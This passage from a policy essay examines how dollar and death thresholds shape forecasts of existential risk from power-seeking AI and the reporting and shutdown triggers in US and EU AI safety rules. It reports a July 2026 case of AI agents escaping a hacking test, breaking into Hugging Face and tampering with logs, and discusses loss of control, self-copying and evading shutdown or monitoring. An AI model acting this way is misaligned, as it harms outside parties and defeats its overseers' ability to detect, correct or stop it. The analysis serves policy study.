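Comparing the classes, however, brings back the common unit. In the Dutch table, ten deaths match €50 million and 10,000 deaths match €50 billion, so the boundaries imply €5 million per death. That is less than half the value the US Department of Transportation uses. If a violation of democracy classed as serious is as bad as a cost classed as serious, it is as bad as losing between €500 million and €5 billion. The usual estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost is near the top of that range.

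The British scales imply a less consistent price. In its 2023 edition, the UK's National Risk Register also used five levels. The lowest covered one to eight deaths or costs in the millions of pounds, and the highest covered more than 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions. Deaths rise about fivefold from one level to the next, while costs rise tenfold. The lowest boundary therefore implies about £1.25 million per death, and the highest about £10 million. Anyone who treats deaths and costs at the same level as equivalent values a life eight times as highly in a large disaster, though probably nobody intended this.

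Ranking threats by their total impact also requires weights. Suppose the five classes count from 1 to 5, and a computer outage scores 4 for costs and 0 for democracy, while a slow takeover of the courts scores 1 and 4. The takeover is worse by 5 to 4 with equal weights, but the outage is worse by 8 to 6 if costs count double. The order changes once costs get more than a third more weight than democracy, and whether they should can't be determined from the scores. ANV faced a version of this problem in 2019, when its analysts added the international legal order as a sixth interest and had to ask how to keep its score in balance with the other five.

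A government doesn't need to weight different harms if it only needs to know when to act. The Dutch method counts society as disrupted when the harm to any one interest is serious or worse, so a grave violation of democracy qualifies even if it costs nothing. Someone still has to decide what "serious" means for each criterion, but for the courts they can ask judges and constitutional lawyers without putting a monetary value on judicial independence.

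The scales are less useful at the extremes. The top class for costs begins at €50 billion, so a trillion-dollar disaster and the end of humanity would both be rated catastrophic. The method also estimates each scenario's likelihood within five years. ANV treats slower dangers separately, as "latent threats" that may build up over 10 to 20 years and pass a point of no return that people recognise only afterwards. Gradual disempowerment would probably belong in this group. ANV describes these threats only in words and does not score them.

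## Does the choice of threshold change the estimate of existential risk?

Carlsmith uses his damage threshold to make a forecast, whereas a government that scores each kind of harm separately uses thresholds to decide when to act. His threshold of a trillion dollars appears in the fourth of six premises whose probabilities he multiplies, so a different threshold would change at least one of those probabilities. It would change the final estimate only if AI systems could disempower humanity without first causing that much damage.

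### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Each probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
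| 4. Power-seeking causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the fourth premise at 65 per cent largely because he is already assuming that people badly want such systems and that unsafe ones look good enough to deploy. If so, somebody will probably deploy them. Developers differ widely in how careful they are, he is pessimistic about international agreements, and he expects careless firms to put pressure on careful ones. The remaining 35 per cent comes partly from warning shots and the incentive to avoid huge losses, and partly from the chance that the systems' abilities are too limited, or their plans too short-term, to do that much harm.

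He gives the fifth premise 40 per cent because he thinks people might still recover from such damage, especially if AI had been improving slowly.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without publishing new figures for each premise. More confidence in the fourth premise alone can't explain that change, because even certainty would raise the estimate only to 7.9 per cent.

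The premises are imprecise, and Carlsmith also warns that the product of their probabilities is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Disempowerment that costs less than a trillion dollars is another such case, though he doesn't include it in his examples.

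### Routes that avoid the threshold

Suppose the first three premises are true. If every route to disempowerment passes through a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of disempowerment is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. If some routes don't, there is a second term:

chance of disempowerment = 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × b

Here b is the chance that power-seeking systems disempower humanity even if the damage never reaches a trillion dollars. If b is 10 per cent, the sum is 0.295, and the overall risk rises from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent. That increase is small compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty, and it is within the percentage point or two he would add anyway. b would have to be about 29 per cent to add two points on its own.

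The next table keeps the 0.295 fixed and varies the threshold. The middle row uses Carlsmith's probabilities with b at a tenth, and the other two rows use invented numbers. The second, third and fourth columns assume that the first three premises are true.

| Threshold | Chance that damage passes it | Chance of disempowerment if it does | Chance of disempowerment with less damage | Product of the six premises | Full risk |
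|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 85% | 33% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| $50 trillion | 35% | 56% | 10% | 3.9% | 5.8% |

A higher threshold makes the fourth premise less likely and the fifth more likely. The risk is the same in every row, but the product leaves out more of it as the threshold rises. Reporting only the product with a $50 trillion threshold would understate the risk by a third.

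The size of b depends on what counts as disempowerment, which is unclear. In his review of Carlsmith's report, published with Carlsmith's replies as *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel says this is where more clarity would help most. He could see that killing or imprisoning everyone would qualify, but he wasn't sure what else would, which made it hard for him to put a probability on the central claim. Carlsmith replied that he would include cases in which people aren't persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on the "cosmic scales" that he thinks would otherwise have been possible.

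People in that situation might live comfortably on Earth while AI systems decided what happened everywhere else, and an assessor might find no damage. Garfinkel also asked about a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith thought it would be a borderline case if the emulations had taken over through voluntary trade that most people would have rejected on reflection. Trade normally adds to output, so a definition of disempowerment broad enough to include such cases makes b larger, while one limited to violent takeovers could bring b close to zero.

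Carlsmith's premises require power-seeking, so they would exclude much of gradual disempowerment even if he deleted the dollar figure.

### If disempowerment counts as damage

A defender of the threshold could reply that permanently disempowering humanity would always cross it. If all harms are given a monetary value, permanent disempowerment must count as more than a trillion dollars in damage, so the fourth premise is true whenever it happens.

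The reply is correct, but it doesn't bring the risk back to 5.1 per cent. If the fourth premise also covers the quiet cases, its probability rises from 65 to 68.5 per cent. The probability of the fifth rises to 43 per cent, because disempowerment is certain in the added cases. The product of all the premises' probabilities is still 5.8 per cent. The reply supports 5.1 per cent only if Carlsmith's 65 per cent already included the quiet cases, but his comparisons with Katrina and Chernobyl suggest he was thinking of damage in the ordinary sense.

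The reply also removes the warning that makes the threshold useful. In a quiet case, the total would stay near zero until people had permanently lost power and only then pass a trillion dollars, too late for anyone to use the threshold to prevent the outcome. Forecasters who saw no large losses would still have to worry about a 10 per cent chance of disempowerment, as before.

Analysts could try to restore the warning by pricing the risk of disempowerment before it happens, but this would make the threshold far too easy to cross. If they valued disempowerment at $114 quadrillion, the total for eight billion deaths at the American value of a statistical life, a 1-in-100,000 chance of it would be worth more than a trillion dollars. Deploying almost any system that might be dangerous would then satisfy the fourth premise, so that premise would be nearly certain and almost all of the uncertainty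 would fall on the fifth.

### A premise about control

The fourth premise could instead be that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and that people will be unable to direct, modify or shut them down for at least 90 days. An example with 1,000 imagined futures, in all of which the first three premises are true, shows how this would affect the probabilities. The division below is invented, but its totals match the figures above.

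| Damage | Control kept, or regained within 90 days | Control lost for longer, without disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 trillion | 300 | 90 | 260 | 650 |
| Less than $1 trillion | 300 | 15 | 35 | 350 |

The restated premise is true in 400 of the futures, so its probability is 40 per cent instead of 65. It excludes 300 expensive failures that people bring under control quickly and includes 50 cheaper ones that they don't. Humanity ends up disempowered in 295 of the 400, so the probability of the fifth premise rises from 40 to 74 per cent. The product of the probabilities is again 5.8 per cent. Every route to permanent disempowerment by such systems still satisfies the restated premise, because permanent disempowerment lasts longer than 90 days.

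The probability of the fourth premise would rise if quiet losses of control were more common than expensive failures that people quickly contain. However, Carlsmith's expectation that people will correct many failures makes a fall more likely.

In this example, the restated premise is also much more informative. A forecaster initially puts the chance of disempowerment at 29.5 per cent. Learning whether damage passes a trillion dollars moves that estimate to 40 or 10 per cent, an average change of about 14 percentage points. Learning whether people lose control for 90 days moves it to 74 per cent or zero, an average change of about 35 points. But a useful threshold must be more than informative, because the most informative event would be disempowerment itself, which comes too late to help.

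The time limit therefore needs as much thought as the sum of money did. With a limit of one week, July's breach at Hugging Face might count, because OpenAI took longer than that to trace it. The premise would then come true early and reveal little about the end of human self-government. With a limit of ten years, it might be too late to respond by the time the premise came true. The premise also needs a minimum scale, or a stray program on one forgotten computer could satisfy it.

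Forecasters would also have to settle the question differently. For the original premise, they could ask an agreed panel to add up losses. For the new one, somebody has to establish when people first tried to regain control and whether they had succeeded 90 days later. If nobody tries to stop a system because it seems to be behaving well, the 90-day period never starts. Some of the 35 quiet futures would still give no warning unless someone regularly checked that people could shut the systems down.

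McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conditional Trees* that forecasters can write fairly concrete tests of this kind. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

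One question concerns what they call administrative disempowerment by 2030. Any of these events in a single country would settle it as "yes":

- AI systems freeze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1 per cent of the population or 0.5 per cent of GDP.
- They prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for at least three months.
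- They limit internet access for more than 10 per cent of the population for at least three months.
- They legally restrict more than 5 per cent of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

Most of these conditions specify how many people lose something and for how long, neither of which a sum of money measures. They would need some changes to replace Carlsmith's premise, because he also requires that the systems seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. Officials may also have chosen to keep a year-long restriction that they could have lifted at any time.

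A second question, about power-seeking by 2050, is closer to Carlsmith's subject. It depends on whether developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system after it does something like seize financial accounts, copy itself or infiltrate important systems. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so a warning shot that people contain can count. The criteria still include a cost of more than $5 million.

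McCaslin and colleagues then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. From the answers they calculated each question's expected value of information, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The administrative disempowerment question scored 3.55 per cent and the power-seeking question 1.59 per cent, while the best of the popular questions from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28 per cent. The highest score, 6.34 per cent, went to a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people responding ineffectively. Eight people is a very small sample, and extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment. But the result suggests that a good threshold would include both the harm and whether people managed to respond to it.

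### How superforecasters judged the premises

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, to estimate Carlsmith's six probabilities separately. They then discussed the questions as a group. Others joined, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. The table gives the final medians.

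| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' first four medians gives a 10.4 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith. The figures are similar because the superforecasters think such systems are more likely to exist but less likely to do that much harm. Nearly all of the disagreement about the final risk is about what happens after the damage reaches the threshold. Carlsmith puts the chance that it would lead to disempowerment at 40 per cent, and the superforecasters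 put it at 5 per cent. The dollar threshold is useful here because it shows that the two sides disagree mainly about whether people would recover from a very expensive failure.

They also disagree about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Measuring damage, in money or any other unit, can't answer that question.

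Low estimates of existential risk are more sensitive to the possibility of disempowerment without a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters see a three-in-four chance that damage stays below that threshold, even when the first three premises hold. If just 1 per cent of those cases ended in disempowerment, the product of their medians would rise by 60 per cent, from 0.21 to 0.33 per cent. The same assumption would raise Carlsmith's total by little more than 1 per cent of its value. Sceptics therefore have more reason than Carlsmith to ask whether disempowerment could happen below the threshold, although their estimate would still be small.

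Multiplying medians is unreliable, however. Between the first and final rounds, the product of the six premises' medians fell from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent, while the group's median direct estimate for all six premises together rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent. Different forecasters supply the median for each premise, so the product need not match any forecaster's view.

The superforecasters also answered a question with no dollar threshold. They gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 per cent chance that loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Together, these imply a risk of 2.4 per cent, which is higher than 1 per cent. But the question allows another 130 years and describes the technology differently, so the threshold may not explain the increase. All these forecasts predate the breaches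 at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests.

The trillion-dollar threshold seems to have attracted little criticism. None of the 12 outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report appears to have made it a main objection, though their estimates suggest that they interpreted it differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar failure, 65 per cent and the fifth, disempowerment, 20 per cent. An anonymous reviewer gave them 10 and 90 per cent. Multiplied together, these estimates give similar chances of disempowerment if the first three premises hold, 13 per cent for Aschenbrenner and 9 per cent for the anonymous reviewer. But Aschenbrenner apparently thought a trillion-dollar failure was fairly likely and usually recoverable, while the anonymous reviewer apparently thought one was unlikely but would almost always lead to disempowerment.

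In a related objection, the researcher Nate Soares suggested that few systems would be capable enough to have a very large impact but still weak enough for people to correct. If so, a trillion dollars of damage would come too late to be much of a warning. Soares merged the last three premises into one, without a separate damage threshold, and gave it a probability of 95 per cent.

He and Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, also worried that dividing an argument into many steps makes the final probability too low. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that unsafe systems will disempower humanity. If she splits the question in two at a trillion dollars of damage and hesitates to go above 70 per cent for either step, her answer falls to 49 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger but adds that a single broad question can hide how many things have to happen.

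### "High-impact" without a figure

In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a three-premise version of the argument that goes straight from the difficulty of building safe systems to an existential catastrophe, without mentioning damage. He gives the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 4.6 per cent. If the damage threshold had excluded a large part of the risk, removing it should have raised the total, but it didn't. This is weak evidence that the threshold didn't exclude much, because Carlsmith had the longer argument in mind and tried to make the two versions agree.

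Another option is to keep all six premises but drop the trillion-dollar threshold. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) uses a version of the argument from Carlsmith's later work, in which some misaligned systems "seek power over humans in high-impact ways". The abstract of the original report has similar wording. Disempowering humanity is high-impact on any reading, so every route to disempowerment satisfies this premise. Carlsmith warned that more exact premises can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios", and a strict reading of the trillion-dollar threshold does this by excluding quiet takeovers.

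The vaguer wording makes forecasts harder to compare. One person might call the theft of a billion dollars high-impact, while another might reserve the term for the fall of a government. They could give the fourth premise very different probabilities while expecting the same events. Carlsmith thinks this matters less for someone working out her own view, since she can keep to one meaning. Thorstad also presents the premises as separate claims, rather than making each conditional on the ones before it. That is enough for judging whether the argument works, but a forecaster who wanted to multiply the probabilities would have to restore those conditions.

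Thorstad's main objection is that an argument that AI systems will want some power doesn't show that they will want enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

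Neither "high-impact" nor a trillion dollars specifies that degree. Many systems that each stole a limited sum and then stopped could together satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise without making the fifth much more likely. In his review of Carlsmith's original report, Thorstad put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 30 per cent if the earlier premises held, and the chance of disempowerment at only 0.5 per cent if that damage also occurred.

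## Which harms count under current laws and company rules?

Laws need more definite thresholds than forecasts do, because a company that has three days to report an incident has to know whether it counts. Lawmakers in the United States have mostly based these thresholds on deaths and monetary damage. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that every American bill it compared defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union also covers harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

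### Seven sets of rules

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

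New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a version in 2025 that set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amended it to follow California's law closely.

Two bills appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the same figures as California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces the similarity to an earlier draft, which largely shared the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has much lower figures of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages.

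In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. None of the federal bills is law. Semafor reported in September that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, had a chance before 2027.

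The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy on which safeguards a model needs before OpenAI releases it or develops it further. The table uses the April 2025 version.

| Text | Money | Deaths | Does loss of control count alone? | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Over $1 billion in property damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | No | Not a criterion |
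| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Apparently not | Not a criterion |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Over $1 billion in property damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | For a report, but not for a shutdown | Not a criterion |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | $100 million or more in economic damages | 10 or more | For a report and for a shutdown | Not a criterion |
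| AEGIS Act (private draft) | Over $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | For some reports, but not for a shutdown | None reported |
| EU Code of Practice (in use) | None | None for defining systemic risk | Yes | Can contribute to a systemic risk |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | No | Harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable" |

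### Defining a risk, reporting an incident, stopping a model

Rules can use the same numerical threshold to set which risks a company has to study, which incidents it has to report, or when a government may stop a model. A threshold that suits one of these purposes may be far too high for another.

When American lawmakers define catastrophic risk, they treat loss of control as a possible cause of harm. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) name loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk, along with hacking and biological attacks. But under the law's definition, a model that evades its developer's control counts only if it could cause the required deaths or damage. The FRONTIER Act has the same structure. Under either text, a model that nobody could shut down would not pose a catastrophic risk if it seemed likely to go on behaving harmlessly.

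Both texts also require the harm to come from a single incident. Twenty AI cyberattacks that each destroyed $900 million of property would cause $18 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold. Carlsmith avoided this problem by adding up damage across all systems and failures.

The FRONTIER Act also uses its definition of catastrophic risk in a cost-benefit test. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced this risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. The $1 billion figure determines which risks are included in this comparison, but it doesn't measure their size. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will kill five billion people. If she values the harm at $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000, and almost any useful product would justify the risk. If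 she uses the American value of a statistical life, the expected loss from the deaths alone is $7.1 trillion. The bill doesn't specify how to value such a harm, so the result could depend almost entirely on her choice.

The texts differ more on incident reports. SB 53 requires a developer to report loss of control within 15 days if it causes death or bodily injury. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* similarly describes the law as covering harms that result from losing control of an agent. The FRONTIER Act's list of "critical safety incidents" includes "loss of control of such model" without requiring a minimum amount of damage or any injury. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

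The two House bills differ on the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, which is again defined by the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could act before the damage occurred, but only if he expected harm on that scale. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of outside computers and then did nothing else, its developer would have to report it, but the government might be unable to order anyone to stop it.

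The Secretary of Homeland Security could act in that case under the AI Kill Switch Act if the system had copied itself outside a structured test. The bill lets the Secretary order a shutdown, or a milder measure, once a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The control-based triggers let the Secretary act before any damage has occurred, which the monetary threshold doesn't allow because it counts only losses that have already happened.

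### Two ways to write irreversibility into a rule

The EU's Code of Practice treats difficulty of reversal as an optional feature of systemic risk. It lists loss of control separately, among the few risks that companies must always assess. A developer therefore can't leave loss of control out of its assessment on the grounds that the damage would be small or that people would probably recover.

OpenAI uses irreversibility differently, as part of its test for which risks to track most closely. Under its April 2025 framework, a risk qualifies only if it meets several conditions, including that the harm would be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI may have changed this wording since then. The condition excludes severe harms that build up slowly while people can still fix them. That is reasonable for a company deciding where emergency safeguards matter most, but it could also exclude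 gradual disempowerment, which people might think they can fix until they no longer can.

The EU's AI Act includes irreversibility in its definition of a serious incident. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the definition, which covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The disruption must be both, so if an AI system shut down a region's power for a week and engineers then restored it, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible and fell outside this category. Injuries or damaged property might still require a report. In the first days of a blackout, when a report would be most useful, nobody may know whether the disruption is irreversible.

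American courts normally require proof of irreparable injury before they order someone to stop doing something, as in the eBay case. The FRONTIER Act would remove that requirement when the government asks a court to enforce an emergency order. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing irreversibility. But the provision applies only after the Secretary has found an imminent catastrophic risk, so irreversibility has no part in deciding whether to issue the order.

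### Do the thresholds put a price on life?

Dividing each sum by the number of victims gives an implied exchange rate. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion and 50 people imply $20 million per victim. The rate is $10 million in both the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses $100 million and 10 people, and New York's original bill, which used $1 billion and 100 people. OpenAI's figures are too vague for an exact calculation, but hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of victims suggest something like $100 million per victim.

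The transport department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which is between the amounts per death implied by the two House bills. At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million and 10 deaths to $142 million. The death threshold is therefore slightly easier to reach than the monetary threshold in the first bill and slightly harder in the second, but the two are roughly comparable in each bill.

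Lieu and Moran's bill would allow the government to act after fewer deaths and less damage than Obernolte and Trahan's. The thresholds do not show that Lieu and Moran value a life at half what Obernolte and Trahan do. Drafters like round numbers, and nothing in either bill indicates that anyone calculated one figure from the other. The $20 million rate also treats a serious injury as equal to a death, which no official valuation does.

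With a real exchange rate, deaths and property damage could be added together. At $20 million per victim, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would total $1.7 billion. But it would fall below the limits for both deaths and property damage in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because neither has a rule for combining them.

The bills also count different kinds of loss. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to property, including intangible property, but excludes falls in the value of shares and doesn't mention lost output. The AI Kill Switch Act counts "economic damages", which is broader. If a rogue AI system caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, with the same $5.4 billion in losses, the total would be 54 times the AI Kill Switch Act's limit. It might not exceed the FRONTIER Act's limit if most of the loss came from cancelled flights and idle staff.

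Inflation would also lower the implied rates. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power and company revenue, but it has no provision for adjusting the $1 billion. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, that sum would be worth about $550 million in today's money after 20 years, and the implied rate would fall from $20 million to about $11 million.

### The Hugging Face breach under each text

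In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without causing large losses. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, nine days after it began.

SB 53 was already in force when the breach happened, but the breach wouldn't qualify as a reportable loss of control because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. This provision offers a better argument for a duty to report, since agents tampered with logs during the breach and OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would deceive their operators. OpenAI could reply that the tampering didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely, and both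 readings seem defensible.

Another duty in SB 53 may matter more here. According to the Center for AI Safety, large developers must send California's emergency services office quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The main model in the breach was unreleased and meant for internal research, so it would be odd for the next assessment to leave it out.

The breach would probably require a report under the FRONTIER Act. This is uncertain mainly because the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the breach fits part of the EU's definition but not the one in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. If the EU's reading is right, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report. The bill also lets members of the public submit reports, so Hugging Face could have submitted one by 16 July, when it disclosed the attack.

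After such an incident, officials could also require one of the largest developers to undergo an extra independent assessment. A shutdown order would be much harder to justify, because the risk has to be present or impending, and the attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI knew what had happened. The agents had, however, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the causes the bill lists, and officials might have foreseen a later attack that did $1 billion in damage.

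Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers the breach depends on the bill's exclusion for anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents began in a structured test but attacked a company that had no part in it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exclusion shouldn't apply to what the agents did outside that environment. However, it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was an attempt to pass the test. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the breach would be a covered incident on several grounds. OpenAI would have to report it within 15 days, and the government could order the company to restrict or shut down the models.

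Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the breach as a reason for the bill. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion, and they could easily fix it by adding that a test ends when a system reaches computers outside the test.

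Europe's rules are also unclear. Under the Code of Practice, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches that involve their models, with a first report due within five days of learning about the model's role. That duty seems to apply here, but it depends on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to a model that OpenAI hadn't put on the market.

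| Text | Would OpenAI have to report the breach? | Could someone order OpenAI to stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Uncertain; perhaps as deception | No such power in the law |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force; probably uncertain for the same reason | No such power in the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Probably not, without evidence of a further imminent attack |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, unless the whole breach counts as testing | Yes, on the same condition |
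| AEGIS draft | Yes, on Anthropic's account | Probably not; a judge would need to find an imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, with doubts about an unreleased model | Not under the Code; the AI Act allows limits on models on the market |
| OpenAI's framework | No duty to report to a government | Only OpenAI itself |

The reporting deadlines start when a developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so none of them would have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. A developer with poor monitoring would also have to file fewer reports, because it would notice fewer incidents. Addressing this would require separate rules that make companies keep track of their agents.

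### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the AEGIS draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

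*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argued that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are now. Calvin objected to the combination of two provisions. The draft seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending dangerous models, leaving that power to the federal government alone, and it made the power very hard to use. The department would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent and explain in detail why no alternative would prevent it, and the judge wouldn't have to defer to the department's view. The draft would also require the judge to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, without a matching requirement to consider the harm of refusing one.

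Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the bill's threshold. A model that seemed likely to kill only a few people would not meet it, and AI-powered fraud would fall outside the three categories however much it cost. SB 53 is broader on fraud, because it covers theft by false pretences when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

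In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes at length a statement answering the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the threshold came directly from California law, and that it didn't free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He thought courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He also accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

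His first point is right about the numbers but omits their purpose. California's SB 53 uses thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties to decide which risks developers must assess and which resulting harms they must report. It gives nobody the power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as a condition for stopping one, so they would limit federal emergency action. The FRONTIER Act does the same, though it lets the Secretary issue a temporary order without going to a judge first.

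Liability is also a weak substitute for an emergency power. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but courts award damages after the harm, and this bill is meant to prevent the harms Weil gives as examples of what nobody could compensate. Cimino mentioned national security powers and export controls as other tools the government has. A broad reading of his assurance is hard to reconcile with CNA's report that the draft prohibits every other agency from suspending a model. Perhaps other agencies could still restrict exports, for example, but not order a developer to stop using its model.

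Mowshowitz claimed that an incident like the Hugging Face breach wouldn't trigger anything in the draft unless it caused $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. That goes too far if Cimino is right that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft would also let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger if limited to the power to stop a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic called in June for governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A significant risk need not be imminent, so the draft appears to give governments less power than Anthropic's earlier proposal.

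### Should dollars decide when to stop a model?

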